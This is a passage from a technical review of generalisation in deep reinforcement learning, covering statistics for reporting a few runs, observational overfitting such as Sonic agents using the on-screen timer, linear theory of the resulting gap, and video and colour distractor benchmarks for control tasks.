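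The agents were weak, with an average normalised return of 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. In CoinRun and BossFight they were clearly behind Cobbe and colleagues' agents at the same stage of training. Keshari suspects this was because the study ran few games in parallel and did not rescale rewards. Agents with more training may put more probability on a single action, in which case the action rule would matter less. It still mattered in Heist after 25 million steps, where greedy play scored 0.92 on held-out levels. The results apply most directly to studies with small computing budgets, and they cover one algorithm and half of Procgen's games.

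With only six runs per game, some comparisons were inconclusive. In BigFish, all six runs beat the floor. The IMPALA-CNN agents averaged 1.22 and the FPN agents 4.42, but the spread was too large for a firm conclusion. Keshari settled on the statistical tests before the final analysis, but after seeing initial results from the same agents.

### Reporting results from a few runs

Reinforcement-learning papers commonly report between three and ten runs per game because more would take too much compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliable such results are by running five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drawing small samples from those runs. The median score across games varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons would have needed 50 to 100 runs.

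Since few laboratories can afford that, Agarwal and colleagues recommend ways of getting more out of a few runs:

- A stratified bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in the overall score. It redraws the runs of each game at random with replacement, recalculates the score, repeats this many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. These intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three.
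- The interquartile mean pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and varies less between samples than the median.
- A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game.

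They applied the last measure to published Procgen results and found that UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the method it had supposedly improved on. The interquartile mean can hide failures on games like Heist because it leaves out the lowest quarter of runs. Each of Procgen's sixteen games supplies about 6% of the runs, so if every Heist run is at chance, all of them may be left out. The interquartile mean therefore can't replace comparing each game with its floor.

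Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because labelling a result "significant" or "not significant" doesn't show how large the effect is. Keshari uses them, correcting for testing eight games at once, but also gives intervals. In BigFish, the difference from the floor is not significant under the corrected test, while the interval for the agents' advantage runs from 0.72 to 3.37. The interval is more informative, but it may be too narrow because it is based on six runs of one game.

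An interval for the average also does not show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one, a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed. A study with three runs would have a 34% chance of including no failures ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). An interval can also be misleadingly narrow when the runs happen to have similar scores. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval was wider after 20 runs than after three.

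More training runs don't make up for having too few test levels. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates the sources of error in a grid world whose agents receive a list of nearby tiles instead of an image. With $n_s$ training runs, $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ attempts at each map, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}.$$

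The first term reflects differences between training runs, the second reflects differences in which maps each run finds hard, and the third reflects luck in individual episodes. The last term reflects how much the maps differ in difficulty, and only more maps can reduce it. This term cancels when two agents play the same maps, which is a good reason to measure the random floor on the same levels that the trained agent plays. It does not cancel in a generalisation gap, because the training and held-out levels are different. In that grid world, about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate between two agents on a fixed set of maps.

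Even the choice of test levels can affect a conclusion. By default, Procgen draws test levels from an unseeded random generator, so repeating a test gives a different selection. When Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns in Heist on each of the three draws separately, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so one draw could have suggested a real difference and another none.

### What to state with a gap

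Most of these items follow Keshari's recommendations, and the last also draws on those of Agarwal and colleagues:

- the average return on training levels and on held-out levels, as well as the difference
- the action rule, which should be the same on both sets
- whether the scores come from one fixed network or a running average during training
- the return of a random policy on both sets, measured with the same levels and test code
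- the number of levels and episodes in each test, and the seeds that selected the levels
- the number of training runs, the score of each run, an interval for the average, and any significance tests, chosen before the analysis

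## Observational overfitting: the Sonic timer, a linear model and tests on neural networks

The Procgen gap mixes the effects of new layouts and new artwork. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the agent sees. They named the resulting failure observational overfitting. Their motivating example was an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* whose choices seemed to depend on the clock in the corner of the screen.

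### The Sonic benchmark

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from three *Sonic* games, in which the player runs and jumps through long side-scrolling levels. Each game consists of zones with their own textures and objects, and most zones have several acts, which share artwork but differ in layout. Each act counts as one level, for a total of 58. The researchers chose 11 test levels by picking zones at random from those with more than one act, then picking one act from each. They left the other 47 levels for training. The test levels therefore contain mostly familiar artwork in unfamiliar layouts.

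The agent earns reward for moving right and loses it for moving left. Reaching the end earns a total of 9,000, whatever the level's length. A bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly falls to zero over the 4,500 time steps (about five minutes) that an episode can last. Each new action starts one frame late with probability 0.25, which disrupts memorised button presses, as sticky actions do in Atari games.

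In the official test, the agent trains on each test level separately for a million time steps, which means the test is not zero-shot. The agent's score is the average return over all episodes in that period, so learning quickly matters as much as playing well at the end.

| Player | Practice on the training levels | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| PPO | Hundreds of millions of steps | 3,128 |
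| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | None | 1,904 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

Practice on the training levels doubled PPO's score but made little difference to Rainbow's. JERK runs right with occasional jumps, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays the action sequences that have scored highest. It beat PPO when PPO had not practised on the training levels, so an agent can get a fair score on a *Sonic* level without looking at the screen.

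Nichol and colleagues also tracked PPO's test scores during training. After about 50 million steps, the agent kept improving on the training levels, but its test score stopped rising. Its zero-shot score had barely risen since the first few million steps.

### What hiding the scoreboard changed

Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until they reached a return of 5,000, then tested them zero-shot from various starting positions in the 11 test levels. To see what the agents responded to, they used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and also clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, because the timer keeps running and the background scrolls to the left.

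The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000. It could not see the platforms or enemies, so it must have learned when to press which buttons. It presumably used the display as a clock for a memorised routine, much as the Brute replayed memorised sequences in Atari games.

That experiment shows that an agent can get high training scores from the scoreboard alone, but not that an agent with a full view relies on it. Better evidence comes from training agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, which raised the average test return from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

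However, the gains are small compared with the gap between training and test returns. If the agents with the hidden scoreboard also reached a training return of 5,000, hiding it closed only 2–3% of that gap. These agents could still see the clouds and textures, and they also faced new layouts, so other visual cues and poor planning could both have contributed to the rest.

Saliency maps alone would not have settled the question, because they show which pixels influence an agent but not how the network combines them into a decision. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) compared maps from several Procgen agents and found that some agents with sharply focused maps scored lower than their best agent.

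### One task with many appearances

To study the problem without new layouts, Song and colleagues start from a single task with fixed states, actions, rewards and dynamics. A level, identified by a parameter $\theta$, determines only how a latent state $s$ becomes an observation:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ is the same on every level and produces the useful part of the observation, such as the character, monsters and items. The function $g_\theta$ varies by level and produces the part that does not help on other levels, such as the background. The function $h$ combines their outputs into one observation.

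Both parts depend on the state. Within one level, $g_\theta(s)$ may identify the character's exact position, so an agent can use it to choose the right action. On another level, the same state produces a different background, and a rule based on the first background fails. Earlier tests often used changing backgrounds that had little or no connection to progress. Such backgrounds can confuse an agent, but they don't give it a shortcut.

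Because the task never changes, $g_\theta$ can affect the return only through the actions the agent takes in each latent state. KAGE-Bench later states this as a theorem. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ acts the same way and earns the same expected return on every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

Song and colleagues connect this to an existing upper bound on the gap. With high probability, the gap is at most the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as the number of training levels grows. To define the complexity, a coin toss labels each of $m$ levels plus or minus, and the policy chosen from those available is the one whose total return on the plus levels exceeds its total on the minus levels by the most. The complexity is this difference divided by $m$, averaged over many coin tosses and many draws of levels.

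The complexity is high if there is nearly always some policy that does well on the plus levels and badly on the minus ones, which requires telling the levels apart. If every available policy ignores $g_\theta$ and earns the same return, the pluses and minuses cancel on average and the complexity is zero. The complexity is harder to interpret in a benchmark like Procgen, because even a policy that reads every image correctly may earn more on some layouts than on others. Under the bound, a high complexity also permits a large gap but does not imply one.

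### Why perfect training scores leave an error

A small linear example, which is an illustration and simpler than the problems in the paper, shows how an agent comes to rely on $g_\theta$. The latent state is a single number $s$, and the right action is $p$ times $s$. On level $i$, the policy sees $s$ itself and also a list of numbers $u_i s$, where $u_i$ is a vector of length 1 that differs from level to level. The policy has a weight $w$ for the signal and a vector of weights $v$ for the noise, so its action is

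$$a = ws + v\cdot(u_i s) = (w + v\cdot u_i)\,s.$$

The action is right on level $i$ whenever $w + v\cdot u_i = p$. Setting $w=p$ and $v=0$ works on every level. But if there is only one training level, setting $w=0$ and $v=pu_1$ gets the same training score, and so does any mixture of the two.

Suppose the policy starts with all its weights at zero and trains by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Suppose also that the vectors of the $n$ training levels are orthogonal, meaning that $u_i\cdot u_j = 0$ for any two of them. The error is then the same on every level throughout training. All $n$ levels push $w$ in the same direction, whereas only level $i$ changes $v\cdot u_i$. As a result, $w$ grows $n$ times as fast as each $v\cdot u_i$. Learning stops when the two add up to $p$, which gives

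$$w = \frac{pn}{n+1}, \qquad v\cdot u_i = \frac{p}{n+1}.$$

The policy is now perfect on all its training levels. On a new level whose vector is orthogonal to the others, the noise contributes nothing, and the action falls short by a fraction $1/(n+1)$. This shortfall is 50% after training on one level and 9% after training on ten.

In this problem, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is $p^2 n/(n+1)$, compared with $p^2$ for the policy that uses only the signal. The solution puts weight on everything that predicts the right action, including the noise, even though keeping weights small often helps prevent overfitting.

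The error disappears once there are more levels than noise dimensions, provided the differences between the vectors span the noise space. The policy must satisfy $v\cdot u_i = p - w$ on every level, so $v$ must be orthogonal to every difference $u_i - u_j$. Since these differences span the space, the only solution is $v=0$, which gives $w=p$. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on how many ways the irrelevant part of the observation can vary. An image can vary in thousands of ways, although the exact number of levels given here applies only to linear policies.

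### The theorem and the role of the starting weights

Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a task with $k$ state variables and $d$ noise variables. The agent acts once. Its action $a_0$ is added to a random state $s_0$, and the cost is half the squared length of the result. The best action is $-s_0$, which brings the cost to zero. Random matrices turn the state into noise, and the matrices of the $n$ training levels are orthogonal to one another. The starting weights are random, with standard deviation $\psi$. After training, the expected cost on new levels is, in simplified form,

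$$\frac{k}{2(n+1)^2}\left(1+\frac{nk}{d}\right) + \frac{\psi^2k^2}{2}\left(\frac{n+2}{n+1}-\frac{n^2}{n+1}\cdot\frac{k}{d}\right).$$

The cost on the training levels is zero, so this is also the gap. The first term is the error from the illustration. Doing nothing has a cost of $k/2$, and the shortfall of $1/(n+1)$ is squared because the cost is quadratic. The second term comes from the random starting weights. Some of them respond only to kinds of noise that never occur in the training levels, so training doesn't change them, but they distort the action on a new level.

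With the default values for the paper's plots ($k=10$, $d=1{,}000$, $n=10$ and $\psi=1$), the first term is about 0.05 and the second is 50. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from the large starting weights. Doing nothing would give an error of only 5, and starting with $\psi=0.01$ would reduce the second term to 0.005. The theorem establishes that a gap remains, but its size depends mainly on how large the experimenter makes the starting weights.

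This gap stays bounded however many noise variables are added, because as $d$ increases, the first term falls and the second approaches an upper limit.

### Repeated actions and extra layers

The gap does keep growing when the agent acts repeatedly. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the next state is $As_t + Ba_t$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, and each step adds a cost that depends on the squares of the state and action. Song and colleagues found experimentally that the gap in this problem grows roughly with the square root of the number of noise variables. They suggest this happens because the cost surface is no longer a simple bowl, and extra noise seems to lead gradient descent to worse solutions. Unlike in the one-step problem, errors may also build up over time, because a wrong action changes the next state.

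They then replaced the policy's single weight matrix $K$ with a product of several matrices, $K_0K_1\cdots K_j$. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the extra layers change the path that gradient descent takes without letting the policy do anything new. Adding layers and widening them still narrowed the gap, and the combined matrix ended up smaller by three measures.

This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which the network's structure or the training algorithm, rather than an explicit penalty, favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The linear experiment is good evidence for it because every version can express exactly the same policies.

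Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) reran the problem in *Invariant Policy Optimization* with 20 state variables, using code from Song and colleagues. The table shows costs on new levels after training on five levels, and lower is better. An oracle with access to the true state has a cost of 32.1.

| Noise variables | One layer | Two layers | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| 500 | 70.3 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
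| 1,000 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 2,000 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 59.4 |

These results fit the square-root pattern well. When the number of noise variables increases 20-fold, from 100 to 2,000, the one-layer policy's excess cost over the oracle rises from 14.2 to 62.6. That is a factor of 4.4, close to the square root of 20, which is about 4.5. Adding a second layer reduces the excess at every noise level, by 70% with 100 noise variables but by only 25% with 2,000. With 1,000 noise variables, increasing the number of training levels from two to ten lowers the two-layer policy's cost from 86.2 to 51.4, which is still well above the oracle's.

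Sonar and colleagues propose IPO, a method that looks for a policy that is optimal on every training level at once. It keeps a separate policy for each level but always acts with their average. IPO updates these policies in turn, adjusting each one to improve the average's performance on that policy's level. A feature that helps on one level and hurts on another should then lose its influence. IPO does much better than the two-layer policy when there are many noise variables, but not when there are only 100.

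The preference for small weights in the one-step problem does not carry over directly to repeated actions. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that see the true state but train from only a few starting states. Many policies are then optimal in training, and the paper proves that gradient descent does not settle on the one with the smallest weights. How well the learned policy handles new starting states depends on which states the system's dynamics lead it to during training. If the system never leaves the directions covered by the training starts, the policy learns nothing about the others. In randomly generated systems, the states visited are usually varied enough for the agent to learn something useful about unseen starts.

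### Control tasks with scrambled observations

Song and colleagues tested neural networks on control tasks from Gym, a standard collection that includes balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving simulated swimming and running robots (Swimmer and HalfCheetah). They turned the true state into 30 signal values, computed the same way on every level, and 100 noise values, computed differently on each. They then trained PPO agents with small fully connected networks on 10 levels. The agents' performance on new levels improved during training in CartPole and Swimmer but not in other tasks, even though the observations were constructed the same way. The effect of misleading observations evidently also depends on the task, perhaps because some systems tolerate slightly wrong actions better than others.

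Larger networks often generalised better, but the effect varied. Extra layers helped in CartPole with the tanh activation function, which maps values to between −1 and 1. Extra width helped in Swimmer with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Networks with many tanh layers were sometimes hard to train, for instance in HalfCheetah. Residual connections made deep ReLU networks more stable and improved their generalisation.

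Song and colleagues say that earlier work on grid mazes found no such pattern, and suggest that the benefit of larger networks may be specific to observational overfitting. However, in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, the larger convolutional networks also did somewhat better on new mazes, so the benefit may be more general.

### Artificial images and the limits of memorisation

Convolutional networks need images, so the researchers passed the state through deconvolution layers, which expand a short list of numbers into a picture. One half of each 84 × 84 image came from $f$ and the other half from $g_\theta$. Although these images do not resemble a game, the networks ranked in the same order as in CoinRun, with Nature-CNN worst, IMPALA-CNN better and IMPALA-Large best. The ranking therefore does not depend on game-like images. Size alone does not explain it either, because Nature-CNN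 and IMPALA-CNN have nearly the same number of weights, about 600,000 and 622,000.

Another test showed the networks only the half of the observation that comes from $g_\theta$, which contains no signal, so an agent could do well only by memorising how each level scrambles the state. On the linear-quadratic problem, Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA-CNN could memorise 2 but not 5. IMPALA-Large, which has the most weights (about 823,000), could not memorise even 2. Song and colleagues conclude that the residual blocks in the two IMPALA networks may act as an implicit regulariser that makes noise harder to fit and so favours the signal when there is one.

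Results from CoinRun cast doubt on this explanation. IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 100 levels there completed 99% of them, so the network can memorise plenty elsewhere. It may have failed on a handful of scrambled levels because the task was hard to optimise with the settings used. Song and colleagues deliberately kept the settings the same for all networks, which is fair in one sense but may have suited some networks better than others. Tuning the learning rate separately for each network could help distinguish one that resists noise from one that merely trains badly on this problem.

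### Large image networks in CoinRun

Song and colleagues also used 100 CoinRun levels to train networks designed to classify photographs. They report returns out of 10, rounded to the nearest 0.5.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v4, Shake-Shake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| IMPALA-Large with batch normalisation | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| MobileNet (v1 and v2), ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
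| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Almost all of the networks fit the training levels perfectly, so their training scores don't show how they differ on new levels. Increasing the depth of a ResNet from 50 to 152 layers made no visible difference. The Relational Memory Core, which compares pixels through attention instead of convolutions, did worst. Song and colleagues infer from this that generalising in CoinRun depends mostly on learning good visual features, and less on reasoning about how objects relate. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one attention network tested on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

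In another CoinRun experiment, larger fully connected networks did better. These agents had an unlimited supply of training levels, so the result shows that larger networks learn more of the game, but it is little evidence of whether they are less prone to shortcuts.

### Measures that fail to predict the gap

It would be useful to predict the gap from the trained network alone, without test levels. Supervised learning theory offers several candidate predictors based on norms, which measure the size of a network's weights. A typical bound is the product of the norms of all the layers and a term that grows with the number of weights. In the linear-quadratic problem, these bounds rose steeply as Song and colleagues added layers, while the actual gap shrank. When they widened the layers, only the product of the nuclear norms followed the gap.

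In CoinRun, the researchers tried margins instead. The margin is the network's score for the action it took minus the highest score among the other actions, divided by a norm to correct for networks that produce larger numbers. In image classification, networks with large margins tend to generalise well. In CoinRun, the norms grew so quickly with network size that the margins shrank, which would wrongly predict that larger networks generalise worse. Margins also give every decision equal weight, but an agent can make many confident, harmless mistakes and still earn a high return, or make a single fatal one. Measuring the generalisation gap therefore still requires held-out levels.

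### Fixed halves and rival explanations

Signal and noise are easier to separate in the artificial observations than in a real game, because they always occupy the same places. Song and colleagues acknowledge that explicit regularisation solves this version trivially, by penalising the first layer's weights for the noise, so they study only implicit regularisation. In *Sonic*, enemies and clouds move around the screen and can overlap, so no fixed set of weights separates them. The mechanism by which shortcuts arise carries over from the artificial task to real games, but a remedy that works on the artificial task may not.

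The ranking of networks may also have a different cause. *Impoola* links the benefit of averaging feature maps on Procgen to lower sensitivity to where things appear. As this explanation predicts, the gains were greatest in games where the view does not follow the character. With 35% fewer weights, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, so size alone is again a poor predictor of generalisation. In an image with fixed halves, discarding position would presumably make it harder to separate signal from noise, which is another reason not to expect the same design to do well on both kinds of test.

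The CoinRun results for large networks fit the same idea. AlexNet, CifarNet and the two VGG networks, which scored 3.0, pass on their feature maps without averaging them, whereas the ResNet, Inception and MobileNet families average them first. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and IMPALA-Large scored 5.5 without averaging, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the idea.

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (NeurIPS 2020) constructs simple convex learning problems in which gradient descent generalises but no implicit preference of the usual kind can explain why. Although these are not reinforcement-learning problems, they show that finding a preference for small weights is not enough to establish that it causes good generalisation.

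Implicit regularisation does not always help. Song and colleagues left open whether larger networks would bring the same benefit to Q-learning. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied methods that learn action values from a fixed set of recorded data. They found that implicit regularisation can favour degenerate features that represent different situations too similarly, and they counteract this with an explicit penalty. Agents in the *Sonic* setting gather their own data, so these findings answer only part of the question.

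### Giving the agent more information

Later methods mostly add information about what should stay the same between levels. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) count two situations as similar if the best action is similar in both and remains so in the situations that follow. Any visual difference between two such situations is probably irrelevant.

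They tested this on the linear-quadratic problem with only two training levels. IPO, extra layers and a penalty favouring few non-zero weights all fitted the training levels perfectly but generalised very badly. Grouping states with the same best behaviour brought the cost on new levels close to the oracle's. However, this method requires the best actions on the training levels, or a good approximation of them, which the other methods are not given.

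Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-based game in which a block must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. When to jump depends on the obstacle's position but not on the height of the floor. The agents learned from examples of optimal play in 18 combinations of position and height, and were tested on 268 others. When the training combinations were widely spread, agents trained with dropout and an L2 penalty succeeded in 18% of test cases, and those trained with random convolutions in 51%. Combining random convolutions with the behavioural comparison raised success to 87%, but this fell to 52% when the training examples covered only a narrow range of combinations.

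In a variant of the game, the agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Random convolutions made agents worse on new red obstacles in this variant, because they taught the network to ignore colour. In the model's terms, colour is part of $f$ here, whereas it was part of $g_\theta$ in the original game. The behavioural comparison can detect this change because red and green obstacles call for different actions.

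Bertoin and Rachelson's method, CLOP, disturbs the network's features instead of the image. During training, it randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the last feature maps, which keeps objects roughly in place but makes their exact arrangement unreliable. On Procgen with 200 easy levels, CLOP narrowed the gap between PPO's training and test returns in 15 of 16 games, by nearly 30% on average over all sixteen, and raised the test return in 13. In BigFish, the test return rose from 4.3 to 19.2. In CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder, the test return fell, but the gap still narrowed because the training return fell further.

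Bertoin and Rachelson describe this as a remedy for observational overfitting, but they use the term more broadly than Song and colleagues do. Procgen levels also vary in layout, so a narrower gap there does not show that the agents stopped relying on irrelevant scenery. A more direct test would change only the scenery.

The problem is easy to avoid if the designer already knows which features matter. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing task with four real state variables and eight spurious ones, which correlate with the best action in training but are pure noise in the test. Ordinary PPO uses all twelve and does badly in the test. A version given only the four real variables avoids this failure because the spurious ones are not among its inputs.

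Nobody can supply such a list of pixels for images, because the same pixel may show an enemy at one moment and a cloud at the next. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) presents a method that aims to learn the separation from the images. It splits each observation into relevant and irrelevant features and gives the policy only the relevant ones. According to the paper, how well earlier methods generalise depends heavily on the data augmentation they use.

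## Video backgrounds and other distractors in control tasks

Several other benchmarks, like the artificial observations of Song and colleagues, change only the image and leave the task the same, usually in simulated robot tasks. If the new image still shows everything the agent needs, any drop in performance comes from how the agent handles the image.

### Natural video behind games and robots

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) put videos of driving cars behind existing tasks. They chose 16 Atari games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced every black pixel with the corresponding pixel of a video. Consecutive game frames showed consecutive video frames, so the background moved naturally. In four tasks with simulated robots (Ant, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah), the video replaced the floor.

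They trained PPO and three other algorithms on the Atari games, and published learning curves rather than a table of scores. With video, agents failed completely in some games and lost little in others. In four games, they also tried a background of random noise that changed with every frame. Agents generally did worse with noise than with a black background, and worst with video. In *Amidar*, for example, PPO did almost as well with noise as without it, but far worse with video. Unpredictability therefore doesn't fully explain why video backgrounds hurt performance. Video also contains moving shapes, which are presumably harder to tell apart from the game's own objects.

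Training and test episodes drew on the same 840 videos. The low scores therefore show that agents have trouble learning a game in front of a video background, but not that they fail on unfamiliar backgrounds.

In the robot tasks, video made little difference. Zhang, Wu and Pineau suspected that the agents weren't using the image, so they replaced all of it with fresh random noise at every step. PPO and another algorithm, A2C, still learned policies as good as those of agents that could see the robot. Agents trained on noise can learn only which actions work best on average. They can't react to a stumble. They also can't replay a timed routine, as the *Sonic* agents that saw only the scoreboard presumably did, because noise doesn't reveal the time and these networks had no memory.

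Zhang, Wu and Pineau concluded that the robot policies ignored the image, and they left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. The noise experiment shows only that an agent can reach those scores without the image; agents given the image may still have used it. Either way, a good score with a video background is no evidence that the agent can separate the task-relevant parts of the image from the video. They recommend the noise test for other benchmarks too. It serves the same purpose as the blind policy used to normalise Procgen's returns.

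### The Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a widely used set of simulated physics tasks, such as swinging a pole upright or making a two-legged figure walk. An episode has 1,000 time steps with a reward of at most 1 for each, so the maximum return is 1,000. The lighting and background never change, so agents don't have to learn to ignore visual distractions.

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three kinds of distractor to six of these tasks, with adjustable difficulty:

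- The camera moves to a new angle and distance. At difficulty $\beta$, which runs from 0 to 1, the angles change by up to $90\beta$ degrees, and the distance lies between $1-0.5\beta$ and $1+1.5\beta$ times the original. At 0.2, that means up to 18 degrees and between 0.9 and 1.3 times the distance.
- The colours of all objects change. Red, green and blue can each shift by up to $\beta$, on a scale where 1 is full intensity.
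- A video replaces the background. More videos make the task harder, up to a maximum of 60. In one experiment, the researchers instead blended a video into the original background at different strengths.

Each distractor can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly during it. The physics and rewards are the same as in the original tasks.

Stone and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn action values. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) also trains a policy to choose high-valued actions, while QT-Opt has no separate policy and searches for a high-valued action at each step. They ran each algorithm without augmentation, with one random crop of each image (RAD), and with averages over two crops (DrQ). When there were no distractors, SAC without cropping averaged 265 after 500,000 steps, and QT-Opt averaged 372. With either form of cropping, both scored between 801 and 836.

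These agents then faced distractors for the first time. The best agents lost half their score at a camera difficulty of 0.2 and a colour difficulty of 0.6. A background video blended in at less than 10% strength had the same effect, though a person would hardly notice it. Whether the distractors moved made no visible difference.

In another experiment, agents trained with the distractors they would face in the test. This helped a great deal with backgrounds, somewhat with camera changes, and hardly at all with colours. Agents learned better when the distractors moved during an episode, perhaps because they saw more variety.

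The main benchmark combines all three distractors in both training and testing. The easy version sets the camera and colour difficulty to 0.1 and uses four videos, while the medium version sets it to 0.2 and uses eight. The table gives average returns over the six tasks.

| Setting | SAC + RAD | SAC + DrQ | QT-Opt + RAD | QT-Opt + DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 836 | 808 | 820 | 801 |
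| Easy, fixed | 182 | 166 | 317 | 299 |
| Easy, moving | 270 | 199 | 343 | 265 |
| Medium, fixed | 113 | 126 | 165 | 170 |
| Medium, moving | 89 | 89 | 103 | 102 |

As a control, Stone and colleagues trained agents with the camera facing backwards, so that nothing relevant was in view. In the medium setting with moving distractors, the ordinary agents barely outperformed these controls.

Varying the camera, colours and backgrounds together lowers performance more than their separate effects would predict. In the easy setting with moving distractors, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its score when only the camera varied, 97% with only colours and 87% with only backgrounds. If the effects were independent, it would keep $0.80 \times 0.97 \times 0.87 = 68\%$ with all three, but it kept 42%.

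### Learning with distractors or meeting them at test

These experiments test whether an agent can learn a task while distractors are present, and whether an agent trained on clean images can cope when distractors first appear at test time. Both kinds of failure can produce the same low return on distracting images, but the training return distinguishes them. The agents in the table above did badly on the same distractors they had trained with, so they never learned the task properly. The agents trained on clean images had learned the task but did badly when distractors appeared.

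An agent trained with distractors can learn from its rewards that the background doesn't matter. If there are no distractors in training, the designer has to supply that information, usually through data augmentation.

Some experiments train on one set of distractors and test on another. When Stone and colleagues increased the number of training videos, returns with the training videos fell. Returns with 30 new videos rose at first and then levelled off, so adding videos alone did not solve the problem.

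Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark to test zero-shot generalisation. Agents train on five DeepMind Control tasks in one unchanging scene. Two test sets change the colours of the background, floor and robot, one mildly and the other strongly. Two more use video backgrounds, which replace only the sky in the easy version and both the sky and the floor in the hard version.

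The RL-ViGen benchmark (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also tests zero-shot generalisation. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) follows its protocol with seven types of distractor. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of recorded behaviour in DeepMind Control tasks. By contrast, agents trained on it learn from recordings that already contain distractors, so it mainly tests learning in their presence.

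| Benchmark | What varies | Distractors during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural video in Atari | Background video | Yes, from the same 840 videos as in the test |
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera angle and distance, object colours, background video | Yes in the main benchmark, no in a separate experiment |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours, or video in the sky or the whole background | No |
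| RL-ViGen, as Park and colleagues use it | Robot colour, background colour, background video, camera position, and the position, colour and movement of the light | No |
| DMC-VB | Fixed and moving visual distractors | Yes, in the recordings |

Studies can use the same benchmark to answer different questions. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trained agents on clean images and used the Distracting Control Suite only for testing, so their returns are not comparable with those in Stone and colleagues' main benchmark.

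The hard video test may also remove useful information. Stone and colleagues kept the floor opaque in the walking and running tasks because they considered it relevant. When the camera follows a runner, the floor sliding past helps show the runner's speed. Replacing the floor with video hides this cue, so part of the drop in performance may come from missing information rather than distraction. Reliance on shortcuts also contributes to the drop. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on details such as shadows, which can correlate with reward in the training scene but may be absent in the test.

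### Why strong augmentation can upset value learning

Most methods for these tasks learn a function $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ when it sees observation $o$. The true future return is unknown during training, so the algorithm constructs a target from the reward it received and its own estimate for the next observation:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'(o_{t+1}, a').$$

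Here $\gamma$ is the discount, $a'$ is the action the agent would take next, and $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. Training moves $Q(o_t,a_t)$ towards $y_t$. Because the network learns from its own estimates, an error in one estimate can spread to others and grow.

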